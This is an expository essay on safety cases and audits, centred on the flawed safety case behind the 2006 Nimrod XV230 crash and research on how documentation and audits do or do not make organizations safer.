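What people do to avoid blame also depends on what investigators check. In the employment cases, judges found nearly as many inadequate as adequate among the policies they examined closely. Employees almost always won something when a judge found a policy inadequate. Judges may have looked hardest at policies that seemed suspicious, so the others may have been better. Even so, an employer who expects a judge to ask how a complaint procedure works, and not only whether it exists, has a reason to fix it rather than just write one and leave it alone.

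## 2006–2009: The Nimrod safety case

People who write defensive documents rarely explain how they wrote them, but after a Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in Afghanistan, an inquiry questioned the people who had written, checked and signed its safety case.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case that the Ministry of Defence had finished for its Nimrods about a year earlier had missed the danger. In December 2007 the defense secretary apologized to the families and announced an independent review (Wired-GOV, 2007). Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, spent two years on it and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He had no statutory powers, and he worked in ministry offices with some ministry staff. But Hugh Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought the Review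 left no doubt about its independence because it named the incompetent.

### The fire

The Nimrod was a military descendant of the De Havilland Comet, and XV230 had flown since 1969. Haddon-Cave (2013) describes its last minutes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of refuelling from a tanker aircraft, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They sent a mayday and turned for Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The crew could not have fought the fire because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they couldn't reach, and that area had no automatic fire suppression.

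The fire began in a compartment called a dry bay, where a duct carried engine air at about 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refueling, when a valve farther forward released the excess, which ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in through the joints. The next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling inside the bay.

If the fuel did overflow, every part of the aircraft may have worked as its designers intended. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* treats this as at least as likely as not. The ministry set up the Authority as a regulator after the Review. An inspector who compared each part with its specification would then have passed them all. The danger came from the arrangement of the parts, which designers had created in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about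 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected it to an extra air conditioning system, which kept the duct hot during flight, and in about 1989 the company added permanent air-to-air refueling equipment. A safety case should catch this kind of hazard because it has to cover the whole aircraft.

### From the manufacturer to the signature

In September 2002 the ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Three organizations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team, which was the customer, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the team's independent adviser.

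The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, shows how each of them failed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" (unresolved) and 30% "unclassified" (with the risk ungraded), and some hazards were in both groups. For many of these hazards, it only vaguely recommended further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

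The project team and QinetiQ could have discovered the gap by reading the reports. The team put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting, then approved the work without reading any of the reports.

The hazard that mattered, fire caused by the hot duct, had its own entry, H73. BAE Systems left it open and unclassified. The project team then had to settle the outstanding hazards itself and graded H73 "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. According to a BBC report copied into a pilots' forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, the team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable" and that it should have been graded higher. Three months after that meeting, a hot-air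 duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call.

The safety case also contained false statements about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority lists several:

| Claim in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment in the affected area would detect and suppress a fire | The area had neither kind of equipment |
| The hot duct was in use only during engine start | It was in routine use throughout flight |
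| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every two weeks |

The Nimrod safety case missed the refueling overflow valve, although the RAF knew from experience that fuel could escape from it and get back into the fuselage.

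A mechanic could have disproved the first claim in minutes with a flashlight, and any pilot could have corrected the second. But nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods helped write the safety case, and very few people at their base, RAF Kinloss, knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to an assumption, shared by everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were documenting something they already knew. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that safety cases written after the fact as paperwork are prone to confirmation bias.

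The assumption had some basis, since Downer explains the safety of airliners largely by their long service records and slowly changing designs. But a clean record is weak evidence about a rare hazard, and much of the Nimrod's record came from younger aircraft that flew less demanding missions and did not have permanent refueling equipment.

The RAF had already lost at least three Nimrods in other accidents, including one that its crew ditched after a fire they could not put out. Haddon-Cave thought people had become so used to fuel leaks that they no longer found them alarming, which he called "normalization of deviance".

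The shared assumption also made the ministry's three seemingly separate checks less useful. Together they may have provided little more assurance than a single check. Separately written programs have a similar weakness, since they tend to fail on the same inputs.

### How well the theories fit

Meyer and Rowan's concept of decoupling describes the result well. The ministry had a regulation, a safety management plan and a safety case, but the crews flew and the mechanics worked without reference to the safety case. The project team didn't follow its own plan. Each organization assumed in good faith that the others had done their jobs, although BAE Systems knew that it had not finished its own.

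The Nimrod's safety case was wrong about pipes, insulation and fire equipment, all of which were easy to check. Decoupling theory suggests that a document should differ most from actual practice on claims that are hard to check, such as whether managers put safety first. But an easily checked claim can still be wrong if nobody is likely to check it, and the people who knew the aircraft weren't reading the document.

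Power's account of auditability only partly fits the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process and ignore the substance. But even a box-ticking audit would have helped here, because counting the incomplete entries would have shown that two in every five hazards were still open. The project team never properly appointed the independent safety adviser who should have audited the case.

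The last phase is closer to what Power described. Once the project team had graded the outstanding hazards, the log would have looked complete to an auditor, but the entry for H73 had become more misleading. While it was open, readers could at least see that the analysis was unfinished.

The Nimrod case best fits Power's claim that checks produce comfort. Haddon-Cave said safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. The Military Aviation Authority adds that the imaginary fire equipment could have discouraged anyone from thinking further about a fire. This helps answer Guillén's question about whether unrealistic plans make people careless. Crews and mechanics can't have relied on a document they had never heard of, but the managers who accepted it and were responsible for dealing with the hazards could have.

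The evidence that people were managing blame is mixed. BAE Systems' vague recommendations of further work might reflect legal caution. But a company worried about a future inquiry would have told its customer in writing about every open hazard, so that the customer shared the responsibility. The desire to finish the work and get paid explains BAE's concealment of open hazards at least as well as blame management does. Haddon-Cave also suspected that consultants made safety cases long partly for "invoice justification".

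The safety case did not prevent the crash, and Haddon-Cave criticized eight people who had worked on it and two senior officers who had run military logistics. The companies first responded cautiously. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems as saying that the cause "will never finally be determined". But one company accepted full responsibility for failings in its safety work between 2001 and 2004 and apologized unreservedly in *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

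### Cuts, reorganization and lost expertise

Haddon-Cave also gave a more ordinary explanation in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the thirteenth chapter of the Review. After a 1998 defense review, the ministry's logistics organization had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the Nimrods, and delays to their replacement kept them flying longer than planned. The ministry reorganized repeatedly. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, let full airworthiness audits lapse, and removed a tier of senior officers above the project teams. Baber told the Review he felt "abandoned" when that tier was removed.

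An airworthiness team had warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force had too few people and that their experience was declining. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave concluded that the cuts and reorganizations were a significant cause of the crash, and that they partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them.

Such pressure can explain why an overworked team did not read its contractor's reports, but not why BAE Systems, which had four years and several hundred thousand pounds, did the work so badly. It also doesn't explain the design flaws, the last of which dates from about 1989. A critic's website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the ministry's airworthiness failings began well before 1998, which would mean the cuts worsened an existing weakness.

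Similar faults have turned up where there were no defense cuts. After the fatal 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, Lord Cullen heard that rail companies used outside consultants to write their safety cases and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". But the railways had recently been privatized, so the comparison doesn't rule out reorganization as a cause. Pennington compares the Nimrod with a butcher's shop whose food safety plan satisfied inspectors before a fatal outbreak. A butcher's shop is too small to have gone through a reorganization like a ministry's, though its inspectors may have been short of time.

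Incompetence accounts for many of the individual errors. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism. But there were competent people at Kinloss who knew when the duct was hot and how often couplings leaked, and nobody asked them.

The loss of engineering ownership explains this best. In Haddon-Cave's words, the project team "outsourced its thinking". It was no longer an "intelligent customer", able to tell whether a contractor had done the job properly. People assumed they could relax because the original manufacturer was doing the work. The aviation regulators Downer described also judged engineers by reputation, but they talked to those engineers constantly and learned who cut corners, while the Nimrod team relied on a company's name.

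The sociological theories help explain how a document with such obvious errors could pass through three organizations without anyone objecting. They explain little about why there was a hot duct near a fuel leak, why BAE Systems concealed unfinished work, or why the project team graded H73 as it did.

### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, which he later called "invaluable", but to make them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. The RAF and its regulator would write them, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that authors would aim to manage risks instead of assuming safety. Military standards defined a safety case as a compelling argument that a system is safe. Haddon-Cave proposed defining it as "reasonable confirmation that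 risks are managed to ALARP", meaning as low as reasonably practicable.

Several of these changes would probably have helped XV230. A pilot or mechanic who had read a short document about the dry bay would have seen that it was wrong. But writing the case in-house doesn't remove shared assumptions, because people who have lived with fuel leaks for years may worry about them least.

Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each risk case and help write it, but he also wanted regulation to be thoroughly independent. These aims conflict, because a regulator that has helped write a case will find it harder to reject.

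### What changed afterwards

Haddon-Cave said the government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. In 2013 he said the new Military Aviation Authority was well on the way to becoming a world-class organization.

In September 2010, ministry staff validating BAE Systems' safety case for the Nimrod's planned replacement compared it with the aircraft and found a short length of uninsulated hot-air pipe in an area that also contained fuel pipes. This broke the design rules. The government canceled the replacement the following month.

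The Authority's own audits, however, found that people poorly understood how to develop and use a sound safety case, especially when buying new aircraft. Too often, the case was just a store of evidence with no argument connecting it to the claim of safety. The Authority commissioned research from Niteworks, a partnership of the ministry, industry and universities. Niteworks reported in October 2016, seven years after the Review, and recommended that the rules clearly define a safety case as an argument that develops throughout an aircraft's life.

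The Authority accepted these recommendations. Its current manual makes the people accountable for the risk to life responsible for the safety case and warns them at length about the Nimrod's failings. But it still uses the name "safety case", and its definition is almost the one Haddon-Cave wanted to replace.

His criticisms also spread beyond the armed forces. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes his list of shortcomings in its guide for inspectors. A November 2025 lecture at HAW Hamburg on the safety case for the RAF's new Chinook helicopters described the present as the "post Haddon-Cave" era. These examples suggest that engineers know about the Review, but they don't show whether safety cases have become more accurate.

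### One crash

Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod. The engineer Nancy Leveson uses it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture" in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*. Wilkinson, reviewing a paper by Leveson, objected that the paper gave too much space to this one well-known failure and that published data, such as those from the North Sea, did not support the criticism of safety cases. The North Sea data also have limits, because HSE based its early estimate of lives saved on the companies' own safety cases.

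Wilkinson is right that the Nimrod example can't show how often approved safety cases are hollow. Haddon-Cave started with a crash, so his evidence has the same limit as Power's examples of audits that went wrong. He listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, but the list doesn't show how common they are.

*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, describes how researchers could find out whether safety cases work. They would have to establish what people need from a safety case, explain how writing one is supposed to meet that need, and then measure whether it does. A simple start would be to choose approved safety cases at random, including those for aircraft that have never crashed, and ask mechanics to compare the claims with the aircraft.

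## 2010–2021: What happens when outsiders look harder

Hardly anyone compared the Nimrod's safety case with the aircraft, so mistakes in the safety case went uncorrected until the crash. Meyer and Rowan had argued that organizations can keep their paperwork separate from their work only while nobody checks too closely. From about 2010, several researchers studied what happens when somebody does check closely. Closer checking often makes people follow the written policy, but it can also cause conflict, and it helps only if the policy suits its purpose.

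### Enforcing a rule that used to be ceremonial

In 2010 the American sociologist Tim Hallett published a study of an urban elementary school he had observed for two years. The school was officially committed to accountability, the idea that teachers should answer for their students' results, but teachers had mostly run their classrooms as they saw fit. Then a new principal began to enforce the rules. The principal was under pressure too, and De Bree and Stoopendaal (2018), in *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation*, mention the influence of the local school council.

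Carrigan (2020), in *Inhabited institutionalism*, describes how the teachers and administrators Hallett studied "recoupled" their everyday work to the policy, the reverse of decoupling. The principal's monitoring upset the routines teachers had developed, and many were no longer sure what the school expected. They called the period "turmoil", morale suffered, and they came to see the principal as an opponent.

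In their Encyclopedia.pub entry *Inhabited Institutionalism*, Cleckner and Hallett explain that a policy can lose support once someone puts it into practice. For example, members of dominant and underrepresented groups could both accept a company's diversity policy while it was only words. When the company makes a genuine effort to carry it out, members of the dominant group may think the new practices unfair, while members of underrepresented groups may find them inadequate.

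A safety case can hide disagreements in the same way. Production managers may sign a document that requires a shutdown when two fire pumps fail, and object only when the pumps fail and someone orders the shutdown. Enforcing a good rule also upsets people, so such conflict doesn't show that the rule is bad. And a study of one school can't show how often enforcement leads to turmoil.

Recoupling can also happen gradually, without a determined new boss. De Bree and Stoopendaal summarize a 2010 study by András Tilcsik, who described how an organization adopts a policy for show and then hires people with the skills to run it, such as quality managers and compliance officers. The new staff take the policy seriously, and if they persuade their colleagues to do the same, it starts to govern the work. A company that sets up a safety department to please its regulator may therefore end up with one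 that can stop production. But people can respond to pressure by gaming it, as John Diamond found among teachers in 2012.

### Following the policy and missing the goal

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, a co-author of the 1983 paper on why organizations grow alike, argued that the old kind of decoupling was becoming harder to sustain because the spread of management science and demands for transparency were pushing organizations to make their practices match their policies. The pressure covered more and more subjects, from protecting nature to employee morale.

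An organization can respond to outside scrutiny by carrying out a policy thoroughly, yet the policy may do little to achieve its goal. Bromley and Powell called this means-ends decoupling. For example, a hospital's cleaners might wash every floor on schedule and sign for each one while infections spread via the door handles.

Means-ends decoupling is harder to detect than a policy that nobody follows. An auditor who finds dirty floors can report that the ward is not following its cleaning schedule. If the floors are clean but the cleaning does not prevent infections, the auditor has nothing to report, and only someone who measures infections or understands how they spread will notice the problem.

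Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling to be most common where goals are vague and nobody is sure what achieves them. Safety work often meets both conditions. For example, nobody has measured how much each objective in the aviation software standard reduces the risk of a crash. The objectives may still be effective, so the lack of measurement means only that means-ends decoupling would be hard to rule out.

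### Why strict rules can defeat their purpose

Frank Wijen, a management researcher in Rotterdam, took the argument further in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014), which claims that the measures that make people comply can themselves move them away from the goal. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as the Fairtrade label on cocoa and the Marine Stewardship Council label on fish. Shoppers can't tell from a chocolate bar how the growers treated their workers, so they rely on the label. Some studies of such standards had found a benefit, others a modest one, and others none or even harm.

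Wijen calls a field opaque when outsiders have trouble seeing what people do, working out what causes what, and measuring the results. He traces opacity to three sources, each of which gives people a reason not to comply. Rule-makers try to overcome these reasons, sometimes at the expense of the rules' goal.

| Source of opacity | Why people don't comply | What rule-makers do | How this can defeat the goal | Wijen's remedy |
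|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many causes that affect one another | They don't know what matters | Write specific, uniform rules | Solving one problem creates another | Work out the side effects before choosing a rule |
| Different practices in different places | They copy the wrong practice | Teach everyone the same "best practice" | The practice doesn't suit local conditions | Keep a few universal principles and adapt the rest to each setting |
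| Behavior that outsiders can't see | They can get away with it | Reward compliance, monitor it and punish violations | People stop looking for better methods | Choose and train people who share the goal, then give them more freedom |

Many standards ban child labor outright, which is easy to state and check. But small farmers told African investigative reporters that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and its children's chances of going to school. Wijen suggests that rule-makers run simulations or write out scenarios before settling on a rule. In a very poor region, they might find that limiting children's hours and requiring employers to provide some schooling works better.

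His other remedies also involve giving up some uniformity. A small fishery with little data may need a different standard from a large one with plenty. Starbucks and Conservation International based their coffee standard on field experiments in the countries where farmers would use it. To help people adopt a standard's goals as their own, its managers can screen applicants, train them regularly and set up clubs where farmers learn from one another. People who share the goal need fewer and simpler rules, and may find methods the rule-makers never thought of.

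Wijen thinks none of these remedies removes the dilemma. A flexible rule that gives honest people room to do better also lets dishonest people do nothing. He concludes that a standard in a highly opaque field can never fully achieve its goals.

This conclusion is stronger than his evidence. Wijen makes a theoretical argument, illustrates it with examples, and asks other researchers to test whether the trade-off exists. The farmers may be right about school, but they also benefit from their children's work, and their worries don't show the ban's overall effect. The trade-off is easier to see in Piper Alpha's sprinkler rule, which inspectors enforced even though complying left the platform with nozzles that kept clogging.

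Wijen limits his argument to opaque fields. In athletics, where results are plain and a few rules are enough, strict drug testing doesn't have to undermine fair play. In *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness*, Wijen and Flowers (2023) later distinguished issues that are opaque because they belong to complex, changing settings from those that people find hard to interpret and act on, and found that rigid standards work for transparent issues. This suggests that a regulator should choose between strict and flexible rules separately for each part of a safety case. A strict rule is fine for a fire pump, because an inspector can measure its flow and engineers know how much water a fire needs. It is riskier for how a night shift reports its worries, for example.

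Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, criticized Wijen's use of the concept of decoupling and asked whether it was drifting too far from its origins. Part of the dispute concerned whether goals exist independently of the people who pursue them. In safety, a regulator and a company partly decide between them what "acceptably safe" means, so two people may disagree about whether a policy has missed its goal, though they are less likely to disagree about whether an explosion has occurred.

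### A hundred hours of safety work

A small example shows when stricter audits help and when they don't. Suppose a company's safety team has 100 hours a month. It spends 40 on documented controls, such as reviewing forms, and 60 on undocumented testing, such as trying to make equipment fail. Each hour of documented controls reduces risk by 0.1 points and each hour of testing reduces it by 0.5, so the team reduces risk by 4 + 30 = 34 points a month.

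The company's policy promises 80 hours of documented controls, but until now nobody has checked. When auditors become stricter, the team shifts to 80 hours of documented controls and 20 of testing. It now follows the policy exactly, and the auditors can report a great improvement. But the total has fallen from 34 points to 18, with 8 from documented controls and 10 from testing. The team would need 32 more hours of testing to get back to 34.

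Whether the shift does harm depends on what a documented hour is worth:

| Risk reduction per documented hour | Total at 40 documented, 60 testing | Total at 80 documented, 20 testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 54 | 58 |

The change equals the number of hours moved multiplied by the difference in value between the two kinds of work. Moving 40 hours at a loss of 0.4 points each subtracts 16 points, and moving 40 hours at a gain of 0.1 each adds 4. The auditors' strictness determines how many hours move. Whether the move makes the company safer depends on the link between means and ends, which stricter audits do not reveal.

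The value of an hour of real work varies. The sixtieth hour of testing probably finds fewer problems than the first, so moving a few hours away from testing may do almost no harm, but moving nearly all of them could be disastrous. Some extra scrutiny can therefore help a company even though more of it can hurt.

The example also assumes that the team really does the testing, which an outsider can't check because nobody records it. Suppose the team does only 10 hours of useful testing and wastes the other 50, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9 points. If stricter audits push it to 80 hours of documented controls and it keeps up the 10 hours of testing, the total rises to 13. A manager who complains that audits are crowding out better work may be describing a team that began at 34 points or one that began at 9. The auditors could ask which faults the testing has found in the past year, but the team can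 prove its answer only if it kept some records.

### How people come to want the records

In the example, the team moves its hours because auditors press it to. Power wanted to explain why record-keeping keeps expanding beyond what anyone requires, even though many people complain about it. His article on this first appeared in 2019 and came out in print in 2021. It concentrates on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets someone trace a summary figure back to the events behind it, for example from a line in a company's accounts to an invoice.

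In Power's model, people first turn their work into simple, standard records, which he calls "primary traces". Others then combine the records into a report on how the organization is doing. With repetition, the people involved start to treat the report as a plain fact about their performance and become inclined to produce more records.

Power describes two competing forces, push and pull. Push is people's resistance to seeing their work reduced to a form. Pull is the appeal of a result that others recognize and of a simple way to tell how well one is doing. Academics, for example, know that citation counts are a crude measure of research, but many still enjoy being cited.

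At first, people keep records mainly because of outside pressure, and they do the minimum or pretend to comply. As the records become routine, objecting takes effort and may put a person's job at risk. Critics stop trying to abolish the form and suggest improvements instead, which makes it part of their own work. Eventually, people keep records out of habit, whether or not anyone asks, and carry the practice into new areas.

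Power illustrates this with a story he describes as stylized but not entirely fictional. A company's chief executive emails a university researcher to say that her work helped him improve the firm. She is pleased and thinks no more about it. Then the government requires universities to report the impact of their research outside academia. The researcher thinks the idea crude, but her dean urges her to write a case study based on the email. The case study gets the highest score. The dean congratulates her, colleagues ask her for advice, and people describe her as an "impactful" researcher. Soon she and her colleagues are seeking out similar emails.

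Nobody in the story behaves badly or is fooled, which makes it more believable than an account in which managers impose paperwork on unwilling staff. It also differs from what Meyer and Rowan expected, which was that organizations would try to minimize inspection, because Power's researcher wants evaluators to look.

The change doesn't happen everywhere at the same speed. Power expects it to go faster under these conditions:

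- The records fit the existing work. Airline pilots accept checklists, which other pilots usually design, because a tick helps them fly and leaves a record at the same time.
- People rate things in their private lives. Someone who scores hotels and restaurants online may find it natural to score colleagues.
- People fear blame. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that followed the Enron scandal, companies recorded their financial controls in much more detail than they had to.
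- The specialists who keep the records have influence. A risk department that reports to the board can spread its methods more easily than a diversity officer who runs one half-day course a year.

The process can stall at the first stage if records are produced only occasionally. If Power is right, a permit log that a crew fills in every day will shape how the crew thinks about safety much more than a safety case that its managers review every five years. The crew would come to see the log as a true picture of the platform, which is useful if the log is good but dangerous if it leaves out the main hazards.

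The model also accounts for Power's concession that auditing can do good. Goals such as transparency or sustainability are abstract and easy to ignore until someone turns them into routine tasks. Recording these goals can distort them, but it also gives them weight in an organization's decisions. Sarbanes-Oxley produced a great deal of box-ticking, but over time it also made the quality of companies' internal controls visible to the public.

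The same could be true of the 60 hours of testing in the example. A manager looking for savings may cut work that doesn't appear in any report. If the team kept a short record of what it tested and what broke, the testing would be easier to defend, and auditors could give credit for it. Stricter audits would then be less likely to pull hours away from it. But the team might eventually prefer tests that produce impressive records, which is why Power describes values as always "at risk" once people start to account for them.

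Power offers no data to support the model. Its last stage seems to imply that people lose their critical judgment altogether, which he doubts ever happens. A simpler explanation is that record-keeping grows because regulators keep adding requirements. Power suggests measuring what share of all work goes into representing, reporting and evaluating performance. If that share kept rising in a safety department for years after the rules had stopped changing, it would be good evidence for the model.

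### An inspectorate that asked about the gaps

De Bree and Stoopendaal studied whether a regulator can help organizations recouple. In 2011 the Dutch health inspectorate began experimenting with system-based regulation, a method already tried in the chemical industry. Inspectors examined the management system, the written processes and instructions an organization uses to reach its goals, instead of checking care against detailed rules. They began each visit by asking managers how they knew they were in control. Many Dutch managers would have struggled to answer. The consulting firm KPMG found in 2011 that only 12% of the country's hundred largest healthcare organizations ranked their risks by priority, and only 4% quantified them.

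This sounds like Power's control of control, but the inspectors also looked for places where the system had lost touch with the organization's goals, its daily work or its results. Six organizations volunteered, and an inspection team spent a day at each. The team found gaps of every kind:

- Between goals and system: an organization caring for disabled people wanted to control its risks but had not included sexual abuse among them.
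- Between system and practice: a hospital had about 1,100 protocols, and nobody checked whether nurses could find the right one.
- Between practice and results: a mental health organization achieved good results in treatment, but it had carried out only 15 detailed investigations despite a large number of incident reports, and it had trouble finding patterns in suicides.

Not every gap between paperwork and practice was dangerous. Staff at one mental health organization could not say where to find the written protocols for dealing with aggressive patients, but they knew what to do because they had trained for it and discussed every incident afterwards. An inspector who judged them by the paperwork would have marked them down even though they were doing their work well.

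When de Bree and Stoopendaal returned the following year, all six organizations had improved their management systems. At the elderly care organization, some staff had first assumed that the inspectors wanted them to tick more boxes, but the quality manager thought they wanted a system that could learn from its mistakes. Departments began to score their own risks from 1 to 5, and they argued about why staff at one location saw danger where staff at another saw none. In a meeting, a manager proposed a way to tell whether an audit had any effect. If auditors find expired food in a refrigerator and find it again at the next audit, the managers have failed to act on what they learned. The same test would work for blocked sprinkler nozzles or unsigned permits, and it requires no theory about what causes accidents.

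The study gives some reason to think that a regulator can prompt recoupling, but it can't show that patients became safer. De Bree and Stoopendaal observed changes in risk scores, meetings and dashboards, and had no comparison group. Both had helped with the project and joined the inspection teams, so they were not detached observers. The six organizations had volunteered, had a reputation for learning fast and faced no penalty for ignoring the advice. De Bree and Stoopendaal warn that the gaps might open again without continued outside attention.

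They were wary of making system-based regulation a legal duty, because organizations might then go through the motions to satisfy the inspector. But a voluntary scheme will tend to miss the organizations that most need it, and compulsion does not always produce empty paperwork, as the first offshore safety cases showed. A regulator could combine the two by requiring every organization to take part and penalizing only those that hide problems or repeatedly fail to fix them. Inspectors would still need to recognize a gap and explain it convincingly, which takes different skills from checking compliance with a rule.

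Sometimes the best way to close a gap is to drop the rule. In *Tackling the problem of regulatory pressure in Dutch elderly care*, Van de Bovenkamp, Stoopendaal and colleagues (2020) studied four care organizations that were trying to reduce their paperwork. Caregivers, managers and outside bodies worked so separately that none of them could solve the problem alone. The organizations made progress by bringing these groups together to discuss where each rule came from, whether it served a purpose, and what good care required. The team with 100 hours could do the same with its auditors, starting with the documented controls that reduce risk the least.

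## 2010–2024: What studies of audits have measured

Power's critics had complained that he picked audits that went wrong, and the Dutch study of system-based regulation could not show that patients became safer. Stronger evidence requires many audits, a measure of what they are meant to improve, and a comparison group. Between 2010 and 2024, several teams met at least some of these requirements. Studies of what auditors pay attention to mostly found too much focus on paperwork, but some studies that counted injuries or measured pollution found that checking had reduced them.

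### What accident investigators say about audits

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, collected investigators' remarks from 44 major accident reports about what an audit could have done but didn't. They sorted these into nine kinds of failure in four groups. In the first, auditors misjudged how serious a threat was. In the second, auditors knew about a problem but did too little as it got worse. In the third, people in the company were confused about what the audit was for. In the fourth, auditors concentrated on paperwork, overlooked the critical hazards, or praised the company while missing the threat, which the researchers call "failing silently".

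*The process safety audit*, by Allford of the European Process Safety Centre, an industry body, quotes the panel that examined BP's American refineries after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City plant. The panel found that BP's audits mainly verified that legally required management systems existed, and that BP did not appear to use the audits to find out whether those systems kept the refineries safe. HSE said nearly the same about the 2005 fire at Buncefield, a British fuel depot, where auditors had checked that a system existed but not whether anyone used it or whether it worked.

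Investigators know which hazard caused the accident, so they can easily say that an auditor should have found it, but the auditor had to choose among hundreds. Like the Nimrod Review, the study starts from accidents, so its 44 cases omit audits that prevented one. *Audit masquerade*, a 2024 paper by the same three researchers, argues that audits provide comfort without treating serious safety problems, much as Power's comfort thesis would predict.

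### Activity that cannot reveal danger

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, described a more general problem they called probative blindness ("probative" means helping to prove something). It occurs when a safety activity makes people more confident without giving them good reason to be.

Suppose an operator at a plant tests the gas alarm every Monday by pressing a button on the control panel, then signs the log when the siren sounds. The button tests the siren but not the detector that senses gas, so the siren will still sound every Monday if the detector failed last year. A year of successful tests provides no information about the detector, but a manager who sees 52 signatures will feel safer than one who sees none.

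Nobody in this example has lied or skipped a step, so an auditor who compares the log with the procedure will find perfect compliance. Yet repeating the Monday test would never find a dead detector. Random sampling of valves can also miss a fault, but repeating it improves the odds of catching one.

A regulator who would accept safe and unsafe systems equally often poses the same problem. At the plant, the operator could solve it simply by holding a canister of test gas to the detector. Many activities are harder to judge than an alarm test. A design review, for example, might catch a dangerous flaw if the reviewers understand the system and are willing to object, but might be useless otherwise.

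Rae and Alexander drew on historical cases, which can't show how common the problem is, but they argue that it also occurs in daily safety work.

### Working for the auditor

Norwegian research on shipping and fish farming introduced the word *auditism* for workplaces where the idea of audits influences how people organize, do and talk about their work. The main symptom is that staff do two sets of tasks, one to run the ship and another to show that they ran it properly. Many shipping companies buy ready-made safety management systems because auditors reliably accept them, then find that some of the procedures don't fit their vessels.

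A bulk carrier captain complained that signing papers took time away from being a good sailor. A fish farm manager said the company needed a procedure for every task because somebody would take the blame if something went wrong without one. On some vessels the captain did all the reporting so the crew could concentrate on the work, the kind of buffer Meyer and Rowan described.

Interviews like these show how people experience audits, but sailors might resent paperwork even if it prevented accidents. The captains' complaints would be stronger evidence if ships with more paperwork had more accidents, but interviews cannot show that.

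In *Making work environment auditable* (2011), Hohnen and Hasle present a "critical case" study of certified safety management systems in Denmark. They chose a case where the system should have worked well, so any trouble they found would probably exist elsewhere too. They found that even systems that complied with the standard had problems with complex issues in the modern workplace. Certification also changed which topics the system covered and how people dealt with them. For example, a missing machine guard is easier to record and correct than exhaustion from an impossible workload.

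Certified companies can miss simple hazards too. In October 2009 a Danish employee lost a hand in an unguarded machine, a few weeks after the employer received its safety certificate.

Allford summarizes *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, a 2011 paper by the Australian researchers Verna Blewett and Valerie O'Keeffe. It criticizes paperwork for its own sake, the use of scores, and auditors who lack independence or competence. Allford adds that scores are a particular problem because some companies tie managers' rewards to them, which gives managers a reason to argue about the score rather than learn from the audit.

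People who do audits describe them more favorably, but they still have complaints. Allford (2015), in *Internal auditing of process safety*, invited about 300 specialists in preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks to complete a survey, and 82 responded. A large majority said their auditors went beyond documents to inspect safety-critical equipment and watch safety-critical work. About 57% said their companies scored audits, and few reported surprise visits. The obstacles they rated highest included weak commitment from senior managers, incompetent auditors, shallow audits, too many audits, and no money to fix what auditors found.

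Nearly all the respondents worked for multinational companies, and only 10% were auditees. Allford also mentions anecdotally that sites that rated themselves highly before an audit tended to do worse in the audit itself.

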